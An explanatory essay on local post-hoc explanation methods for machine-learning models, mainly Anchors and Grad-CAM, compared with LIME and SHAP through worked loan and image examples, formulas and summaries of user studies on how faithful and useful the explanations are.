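# Anchors and Grad-CAM: how well post-hoc explanations identify what drove a single model decision

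## What it means to explain a single decision

Anchors (2018) and Grad-CAM (2016) each explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model. Anchors gives a short if-then rule. For an approved loan, the rule might be that if an applicant has this level of income and no missed payments, the lender's model will almost always approve the loan, whatever else is on the form. Grad-CAM works on image networks. It lays a heatmap over the picture, with warm colours on the regions that raised the network's score for, say, "pneumonia". Both methods are needed because a modern model may pass hundreds of inputs through millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a refusal or a diagnosis directly from them.

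Anchors and Grad-CAM both give local explanations, which account for a model's prediction on one input rather than for the model as a whole. A feature that matters a great deal across all inputs may be irrelevant to a particular one. Both methods are also post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation after the model is trained. A short decision tree needs no such procedure, since the path from root to leaf is the calculation. People use both methods for attribution, which means identifying the inputs, or parts of an input, that account for a prediction.

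An attribution describes the model and does not predict what will happen when someone changes a fact in the world. For example, a higher salary may also change an applicant's savings and debts, which are inputs too. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing the model's behavior with real-world effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

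### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models, argues that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous.

It is easy to build an explanation that sounds sensible but does not reflect how the model reached its decision. Suppose a developer trains a text generator to explain a model's predictions, using reasons that people wrote as training data. The generator will produce sensible-sounding reasons regardless of what the model computed, because training rewarded only resemblance to human reasons. Readers will have trouble noticing this because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

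An explanation can also be useful without showing what drove the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees it with a forecast of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning, since an absurd explanation would at least invite a check.

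The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, which can give conflicting results.

### One rule, several answers

Even when the whole model is known, "the inputs that drove the decision" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have sufficient income or a guarantor, and refuses all others. If each feature is present in half of applicants, independently of the other, the model approves three applicants in four.

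Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or a guarantor, and one applicant has both. A feature is sufficient for a decision if holding it fixed guarantees that decision whatever the other inputs are. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2020) measure sufficiency by holding the feature fixed, varying the other inputs, and counting how often the decision stays the same. Income and the guarantor each score 100%, so both are sufficient. Anchors searches for conditions of this kind. A feature is necessary, in the "but-for" sense, if changing it alone would change the decision. Neither feature is necessary here, because the applicant would still get the loan with only one of them.

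Contribution is a different notion again. The usual way to compute it is the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for this applicant (1, for approval) and its average output (3/4). Reveal the features one at a time, record how far each moves the expected output, and average over every order. If income comes first, the chance of approval rises from 3/4 to 1 and the guarantor adds nothing. If the guarantor comes first, income adds nothing. Hence:

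income's credit = 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/8

The guarantor gets 1/8 as well, and the two credits add up to the missing quarter.

Now consider an applicant who has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor. Insufficient income alone does not guarantee refusal, because half of the applicants with insufficient income have a guarantor. Refusal is guaranteed only when both are missing. Each absence is still necessary, because changing either one reverses the decision. Learning of one absence lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, and learning of the other then lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, each absence changes the expected output by −3/8, the mean of −1/4 and −1/2.

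| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient on its own | Necessary (but-for) | Shapley value (income, guarantor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and guarantor | Approved | Either feature | Neither feature | +1/8, +1/8 |
| Income only | Approved | Income | Income | +3/8, −1/8 |
| Neither | Refused | Neither absence | Either absence | −3/8, −3/8 |

For the applicant with income only, every notion picks out income. In the other two rows the Shapley split is equal, even though the approved applicant could lose either feature and still be approved, while the refused applicant needs to gain only one. Someone who sees only the equal split cannot tell these two cases apart.

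*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proves that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of a random set of other features, which is why it can't replace the but-for test. The paper also uses "necessity" differently from the but-for test, to mean the share of cases with a given outcome in which the feature was present. By that measure, income scores 2/3 for approval because two thirds of approved applicants have it. That score describes approvals in general, but the applicant with both would still get the loan without the income.

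Shapley values also depend on the comparison, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. When the applicant with both features is compared with a single applicant who has neither, instead of with the average, each feature gets a credit of 1/2. Both credits are zero if the comparison is with someone who has income and no guarantor, whom the model also approves. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that no attribution method is free of such choices. That seems right, and it means that a list of credits is incomplete without its reference point.

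### LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is the first of two other widely used methods that serve as comparators. It makes many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model, limited to a few features, to the outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. The aim is local fidelity, a close match to the original model near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. For example, an unweighted linear fit to the lender's rule across the four possible applicants gives each feature a coefficient of 1/2 and predicts 1.25 for the applicant with both,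 where the model's output is 1. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that LIME's random sampling adds further uncertainty.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for a given input among the features. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one term per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the terms sum to the model's output, missing features get no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its effect grows. An exact calculation covers every subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP methods usually approximate, often by treating the features as independent. If every applicant with a guarantor in fact had a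 sufficient income, this approximation would still include the model's output for nonexistent applicants who have a guarantor but an insufficient income.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, three men earned $5 because the best score among them was five; the others scored four and zero. Shapley values give the men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the competing methods. But the participants already knew the payout rule. The result supports Shapley values as a fair division of credit, but it provides little evidence about whether SHAP recovers the workings of a model that nobody understands. Jacovi and Goldberg list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

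Mothilal and colleagues tested how much the meanings differ on real data by searching for changed inputs that would reverse the model's prediction in 200 random test cases. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they first let the search alter only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP had ranked highest. It found fewer than half of the reversals they asked for, and often under 30%. When it could alter everything outside the top three, it found almost all of them. Freezing a top-ranked feature hardly hindered the search either, so these features were not sufficient. However, seventeen features leave far more room for change than one, and Mothilal and colleagues attribute the result partly to the number of features. On LendingClub loans, where one input was the lender's own grade for the loan, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce a single reversal. *Sufficient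 and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports the same general failing for many common post-hoc methods. A high rank from LIME or SHAP is therefore a poor guide to what to change, unless one feature dominates.

### Feature maps, class scores and gradients

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of a convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, each a grid of learned weights, typically 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. A further step commonly sets negative totals to zero. The grid of values that one filter produces is its feature map, which *Deep Learning Techniques for Medical Image Segmentation*, a review, describes as highlighting the effect of that filter on the input. For example, a filter with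 positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives large values wherever a bright area has a dark one to its right.

Feature maps keep the layout of the image, so the top left of a map corresponds to the top left of the picture. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier layers, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as fur or the rim of a wheel. Pooling layers shrink the maps, which makes the last maps coarse.

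The end of the network turns these last maps into one score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax, as described in *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024). This matters because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" has fallen.

The remaining ingredient is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a given value in a feature map changes. The simplest case, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) treats in an appendix, is a network that averages each final map, multiplies the average by a learned weight and adds up the products. Suppose a map has four values, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and a weight of 2. Its average is 1, so it adds 2 to the score. Raising any one of the four values by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere, even in the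 three places where the filter detected nothing, because it measures only how sensitive the score is to each value. Grad-CAM combines the gradients with the maps themselves to make its heatmap.

"What drove the decision" can also mean sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The lender's rule can be written as a score equal to income plus guarantor, capped at 1. For the applicant with both, a slight change in either input leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero even though each feature is sufficient for approval.

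### Three positions

Designers of these methods generally hold that they reveal what mattered, and some evidence supports this. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that were simple enough that the features they used were known, at most ten per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. A rival procedure that removed one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees because, as with the lender's "or", changing a single feature often left the prediction the same.

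They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf but no husky stood in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. Snow is an implausible reason to call an animal a wolf, but the explanation correctly identified it as what the model used. However, the experimenters had planted the flaw and knew where to look.

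The opposing position is that post-hoc explanations should not support consequential decisions at all. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models that are interpretable by design. Watson and colleagues cite her for the view that post-hoc methods do more harm than good. The danger, as with the judge, is that a person acts on an account of the model that may be wrong and has no way to check it.

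Jacovi and Goldberg defend a middle position, in which such explanations are useful for limited, tested purposes. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will therefore mislead for some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. They also apply the same tests to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. On this view, the wolf experiment supports using LIME to look for accidental cues in image data, but using it to tell an applicant why the lender refused a loan would need separate evidence.

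## Anchors: the case for explaining a decision by a rule

A LIME explanation does not show how far from the original input it still holds. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, designed Anchors to remove this weakness. *Anchors* (2018) illustrates the problem with a neural network that labels sentences as positive or negative. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight when explaining a sentence that contains "not bad", but a negative weight when explaining one that contains "not good". Each explanation is accurate near its own sentence, but someone who has seen only the first may expect "not" to push other sentences towards a positive label too.

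Ribeiro and colleagues judge an explanation by whether people can use it to predict the model on new inputs. Their measure, human precision, is the share of correct predictions among the cases where a person feels able to predict the model. Low human precision means that people are often wrong when they feel confident, so they have not understood the model. Linear explanations also take more effort to apply, because the reader has to add up weights.

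An anchor gives a condition instead of weights. For the first sentence, the rule is that if both "not" and "bad" appear, the network will almost always answer "positive", whatever the other words are. If either word is missing, the rule does not apply, and the reader knows not to predict from it.

### Precision, coverage and the objective

A rule here is a list of conditions joined by "and", all of them true of the input that needs explaining. To test a rule, the method generates altered versions of the input that still satisfy it and runs the model on them. The procedure that generates them is the perturbation distribution. Two quantities then describe the rule:

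precision = the probability that an altered input satisfying the rule receives the original prediction

coverage = the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule in the first place

A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. That alone is too easy to achieve. A rule that lists every feature of the input has a precision of 1, but it applies to almost nothing else. The method therefore looks for the anchor with the greatest coverage:

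maximise coverage, subject to P(precision ≥ 0.95) ≥ 1 − δ

The formula includes an outer probability because nobody can compute precision exactly for an arbitrary model. The method has to estimate precision from samples, and δ is the accepted risk that the true value is below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.95 and δ at 0.05, up to 5% of altered inputs may break the rule, and there is up to a 5% chance that the rule's true precision is below 0.95.

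*Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier workshop paper (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), searched for the shortest precise rule instead. Short rules are easier to read and usually cover more cases, but length is only a proxy for coverage, which the 2018 version optimises directly.

### Altering tables, text and images

Both quantities depend on how the method alters the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues propose a different procedure for each kind of data.

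For tables, the procedure holds the features in the rule at the applicant's values and copies all the others from a single random row of a validation dataset. The copied features are therefore consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the fixed ones. On LendingClub data, one anchor was that the model predicts a bad loan when the FICO credit score is 649 or less. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also included the size of the loan. On data about people released from prison, an anchor for predicted re-arrest included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail.

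For text, the procedure replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. The altered sentences keep the original length and mostly still read as sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same idea to a system that answers questions about photographs. For one photograph of a dog, the word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The system answered "dog" even when asked "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

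For images, Anchors builds rules from superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, because single pixels are too small a unit. It keeps the patches in the rule and pastes another picture over the rest. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a network had labelled a photograph "beagle", the network was still more than 90% confident when the dog's face appeared underwater or attached to a human body. They took this to suggest that the network did not need legs or a plausible setting to recognise a beagle. They also acknowledge that these composites are unrealistic and that explanations based on them do not support comparisons between images.

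### The search

Testing every possible rule is impractical. An applicant with 12 recorded features satisfies 4,096 (2^12) rules, and testing each one would take many runs of the model. The search therefore starts with an empty rule and adds conditions to it.

The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time, producing one candidate rule for each feature. It then has to find the candidates with the highest precision while running the model as few times as possible.

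Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each rule corresponds to a machine, and each play corresponds to drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The result is scored 1 if the prediction matches the original prediction and 0 if it does not, so a rule's average score estimates its precision.

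Anchors uses an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, to choose which candidate rule to sample from next. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. At each step it samples once from the rule with the highest estimated precision and once from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than a set tolerance, 0.1, above the first rule's lower bound. Clearly bad rules therefore get few samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's.

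The best candidate rule is not necessarily an anchor. If 0.95 lies between the rule's two bounds, the search keeps sampling until both bounds are above 0.95 or both are below it.

The full method uses a beam search, which keeps the 10 best rules in each round and extends all of them in the next. A search that kept only one rule per round could never undo a bad early choice, and it would stop at the first precise rule even if another covered more. When a rule passes the 0.95 check, the beam search stores it if it covers more than the best anchor so far. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search also drops any candidate that covers no more than the stored anchor. It ends when no candidates remain, which must eventually happen because in the worst case it reaches the rule that lists every feature.

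The statistical guarantee applies to precision, but the beam search can still miss the rule with the widest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left the effect of their settings (a beam of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05) to future work.

### The refused applicant, by hand

In the lender example, approval takes sufficient income or a guarantor, and half of applicants have each. For the applicant who has neither, the search goes through these rules:

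| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 1/4 | 1 |
| Insufficient income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Insufficient income and no guarantor | 1 | 1/4 |

The empty rule's precision is the model's overall refusal rate. In the first round, the search tries each condition alone, and a modest number of samples is enough to show that neither rule reaches a precision of 0.95. The beam is wide enough to keep both, and in the second round both extend to the same two-condition rule.

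The model refuses every altered applicant who satisfies the rule "insufficient income and no guarantor". This isn't known in advance, so the search has to sample until the lower bound on the rule's precision passes 0.95. If the true precision were only 0.95, a run of 59 matching predictions would occur less than 5% of the time, so a single check would need about 60 samples. KL-LUCB needs more because it checks its bounds repeatedly. The search then returns the rule, which has a coverage of 1/4.

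The result would change if guarantors were rare. Suppose only one applicant in fifty has one. Insufficient income alone then has a precision of 0.98 and a coverage of 0.5, so it is an anchor. The two-condition rule covers only 0.49, so the search drops it. The model is unchanged, and finding a guarantor would still reverse the refusal, but guarantors no longer appear in the explanation. An anchor therefore depends on both the model and the particular population of altered inputs.

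### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users, programs that apply an explanation mechanically to new cases. They used three tabular datasets: the recidivism data, the LendingClub data and "adult", where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network on each dataset. Precision here is the share of the program's predictions on a separate test set that matched the model's, and coverage is the share of test cases on which the program made a prediction.

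For boosted trees on the adult dataset, anchors had a precision of 96.2%, compared with 81.0% for a "naive" user who applied each LIME explanation to every case. Across all nine combinations of dataset and model, precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% for anchors and from 65.7% to 81.0% for naive LIME.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the naive LIME user predicted every test case, while the anchor user predicted only 9.7% of them on the adult dataset with boosted trees. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a second LIME user, who made a prediction only when the linear formula gave a high enough probability. They tuned the cut-off on the test set until this user's precision matched the anchor user's. The tuned LIME user covered more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, including adult with boosted trees, where it covered 20.2%.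 The anchor user covered more in the other four, including all three models of the LendingClub data.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no real user could tune LIME like this, because it requires knowing the model's answers in advance, and the right cut-off varied from 67% to 91%. The experiment therefore supports the original complaint that LIME's explanations don't show the reader where to stop trusting them. It doesn't show that rules capture more of a model than weights do, because LIME can be just as precise when the reader knows the right cut-off.

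Coverage was sometimes tiny, averaging 1.1% of new cases for the neural network on the recidivism data. Understanding the model as a whole would therefore take many anchors, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing a set that together covers as many cases as possible. For the boosted trees on the same data, one anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, and ten chosen this way covered about half.

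### The study with 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. For the adult and recidivism data, each student looked at 10 of the model's predictions without explanations and tried to predict its output for 10 new people. They repeated the test after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student used anchors on one dataset and LIME on the other. The researchers told the students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

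| Data and explanations seen | Precision | Share answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Adult, one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Adult, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Adult, two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Adult, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism, one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
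| Recidivism, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism, two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Students with anchors answered faster in every comparison, and their precision was usually high. The result was clearest for the question-answering system. After one anchor, students predicted its answers for two photographs with 93.0% and 98.9% precision, against 57.5% and 76.3% after one LIME explanation. For the first photograph, their precision was slightly lower with LIME than with no explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

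The exception is the adult dataset after two explanations, where precision was 89.9% with LIME and 87.4% with anchors. That gap is small, but the students with LIME also answered more often. Multiplying average precision by the average share of cases answered gives roughly 71 right and 8 wrong per 100 cases with LIME, and 54 right and 8 wrong with anchors. Anchors did better on the recidivism dataset, with 43 right and 2 wrong, against 46 right and 17 wrong with LIME. The 26 students were split between the two methods, so each figure rests on roughly 13 people, and none of these differences is strong evidence alone.

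All of these tests measure how well a person can predict the model's output on new cases. This is relevant to what drove a decision but doesn't settle it, because a person can also predict well from a feature that only tends to accompany the real cause.

### Later tests with people

The result depends heavily on letting participants answer "I don't know". In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) required an answer for every case. They tested 32 undergraduates on the adult data and on short film reviews, using LIME, Anchors and three other methods. They also chose the cases so that the model was wrong half the time, because otherwise a participant could score well by working out the true answer and assuming the model's prediction matched it.

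The participants predicted the model's output twice, before and after seeing explanations, to isolate the effect of the explanations. In one version of the test, they predicted its output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted its output for an edited copy.

On the adult data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from a starting average of about 71%. Anchors raised it by 5.01 points, which was not statistically significant. On film reviews, the gains were 1.71 points for Anchors and 0.99 for LIME, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Hase and Bansal urge caution because their margins of error are wide. For Anchors on the adult data, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14, so the study does not establish whether anchors help.

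One of their failures shows how an anchor can be no help in predicting the model's answer. The model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited copy began "A teary film" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied without "bittersweet", so a reader could not tell from it that the model's answer would now be negative. In the 2018 study, a participant in this position would have answered "I don't know" without penalty, whereas Hase and Bansal required a guess and counted it.

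Which design is fairer depends on the use. A rule with clear limits helps an auditor who can set unclear cases aside. A refused applicant wants to know what would happen if a particular fact changed, and the rule often doesn't cover that question.

Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, found less favourable results with 23 crowd workers and the adult data. After seeing anchors, workers predicted the model better in 19% of cases and worse in 31%. LIME improved predictions in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%. The researchers' own method, which writes explanations in ordinary sentences, improved predictions in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. They had an interest in their method doing well, so that comparison deserves some suspicion, but this doesn't obviously explain why anchors worsened predictions more often than they improved them. A separate group of 25 participants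 found anchors informative but marked them down for applying to so few cases.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six ways of displaying explanations of loan recommendations, with 438 mostly non-expert participants. Every display used the same ranking of features, by default the one from SHAP, so that only the design would differ. Comprehension scores were lowest for Anchors, at 23.0, and highest for LIME, at 41.2. However, the questions included which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed the model towards yes or no, and an anchor reports neither. The low score shows that a rule is a poor format for conveying the strength and direction of each feature, which Anchors was never meant to do. This still matters in practice, because lay readers may well want that information.

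There is less evidence for images. *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) reports a pilot study in which participants who saw an anchor identified the original object 75.64% of the time. This tests whether people can recognise the object from the visible patches, which is closer to measuring plausibility than to predicting the network's behaviour.

Predicting a model's output is also a different task from making a good decision with its help. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 people to judge either whether a person had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. One third worked alone, one third saw a model's prediction, and one third saw the prediction with an anchor. The researchers chose anchors because people in the 2018 study had used them to predict a model's output with high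 precision.

On the income task, seeing the model's prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding the anchor did not significantly improve it further. On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. Anchors also did not help people notice when the model was wrong. This makes sense because precision measures agreement with the model's own prediction, so even a wrong prediction can have a perfectly precise anchor.

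### Long rules, empty rules and conflicts

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors work poorly near a decision boundary, where small changes to the input reverse the prediction. Their example is a man in the adult dataset to whom the model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine of a possible twelve conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country. A rule that long applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the case was close. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, although people may still apply it too broadly. Predictions of very rare classes can have the same problem. The weakness in close cases is awkward for lending, because applicants have most reason to contest marginal refusals.

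At the other extreme, the search sometimes returns an empty rule with a coverage of 1, according to Alibi's *Anchors*, the manual page for an open-source implementation. This happens when the model gives the same answer to nearly every altered input, as is common with very imbalanced data. If a lender's model approved 97% of applicants, an approved applicant's anchor could be empty, since approval is already 97% likely without any condition.

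Two anchors may also conflict. Each allows some exceptions, so a new case can satisfy one rule that predicts approval and another that predicts refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is unlikely, because anchors have high precision and the method prefers sets of anchors with little overlap. If it did happen, they would alert the user, investigate further and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

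### Present use and speed

Anchors remains in use. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a common baseline for attribution methods, although they treat it as a borderline case because a rule does not score each feature. Researchers have applied it to a COVID-19 triage system, vegetation maps and deepfake detection. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) prove in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that it gives meaningful results for simple linear text classifiers.

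The Alibi software builds on code by the 2018 paper's first author and keeps the default threshold of 0.95, but adds other ways of altering text and images. It may return a rule that misses the threshold if the binning of numerical features makes it unreachable. In the manual's example from the adult data, the anchor for a predicted income of $50,000 or less is that the person has never married and is recorded as someone's child. This rule has a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13. The software also returns examples where the rule held but the prediction changed.

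Speed is a larger obstacle, because every sample requires a run of the model. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on the adult data, but 513 seconds per short film review for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Sampling also costs money when the model is a commercial service that charges per call.

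Their method saves time by reusing earlier rules to skip the first rounds of the search. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an early, loose version of the rule, with a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces each feature in that input's rule with the closest one in the new input. For example, a rule containing "best" might become a rule containing "nice". The ordinary search then continues from this rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

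For Llama 3, this cut the average time from 513 to 59 seconds, a speedup of 8.74 times, and the number of samples by 87%. The speedup for the smaller models was about two times or somewhat less. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for both methods, compared with 0.05 in the 2018 paper, so the anchors they timed have a much weaker guarantee of precision.

The faster search also produced slightly worse rules. For Llama 3, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored rules that do not quite fit the new input, so the search has to add conditions to restore precision. Users can require a closer match before a rule is reused, but the memory then takes longer to become useful.

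## Grad-CAM: the case for explaining a decision by a heatmap

Anchors uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it has to run the model many times to explain one prediction. Grad-CAM uses values from inside an image network. It needs one forward pass, which calculates the class scores as usual, and part of one backward pass, which calculates gradients.

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* to produce heatmaps that are specific to one class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" should mark the cat and not the dog. Earlier methods that could do this either had to run the network on many altered copies of the picture or worked only with certain kinds of network. Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network without redesign or retraining.

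Grad-CAM has become one of the most common ways to explain an image classifier. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reports that it has more than 20,000 citations. Some users are careful about what they claim for it. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) shows a Grad-CAM map for one correctly classified leaf and presents it only as an illustration, not as an outline of the diseased area.

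### From gradients to a heatmap

The calculation usually starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as the best compromise between recognising large patterns and keeping spatial detail. In their tests, the heatmaps located the object less accurately as they used earlier layers.

For a chosen class, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map. It then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map:

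weight of map k = average, over all positions, of the gradient of the class score with respect to map k

A positive weight means that strengthening the whole map slightly would raise the score. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results position by position and sets negative totals to zero, a step known as ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(weight 1 × map 1 + weight 2 × map 2 + …)

Finally, it scales the values to between 0 and 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smoothly filling in the values between grid points.

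Suppose the last layer of a small network produces two 2-by-2 feature maps, and someone asks for the "cat" heatmap.

| Position | Map 1 | Gradient, map 1 | Map 2 | Gradient, map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |

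Each map's weight is its average gradient, 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2. At the bottom left, for example, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing by the largest value gives 1 at the top left, 0.4 at the bottom left and 0 on the right, so the heatmap highlights the left side of the picture.

Asking about a different class changes the gradients but not the feature maps. If the weights for "dog" were −0.2 and 0.4, the sums would be −0.8, 1.2, 0 and 2.0, and the heatmap would highlight the right side instead.

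Averaging the gradients discards how they vary by position. The gradient for map 1 is four times as large at the top left as at the bottom right, but Grad-CAM applies 0.5 to both positions. HiResCAM, a later method, keeps the separate gradients because averaging can colour regions that the network could not have used.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Removing it raised the error rate in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing each gradient with its absolute value lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but they kept the original version, partly because its maps looked better. They based both choices on where the object was and how the map looked, which is evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness.

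For VGG-16, a standard network used in most of the original experiments, the heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells before it is enlarged. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that this low resolution is why one map missed some thin bicycles.

Besides class scores, Grad-CAM can explain any output for which a gradient exists, such as a caption or an answer to a question. In one example, a system was asked the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that count against an answer, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation. This map marks the regions to remove to make the network more confident in the answer, but it does not establish that removing them would change the decision.

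### The connection to CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced a year earlier. CAM works only on networks that average each final feature map and pass the averages through a single linear layer. If each map has Z positions and w_k is the learned weight for map k, then:

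class score = Σ over maps of w_k × (average of map k)

= (1/Z) × Σ over positions of [Σ over maps of w_k × (value of map k at that position)]

The second line only changes the order of addition. The part in square brackets gives one number for each position, and those numbers are CAM's heatmap.

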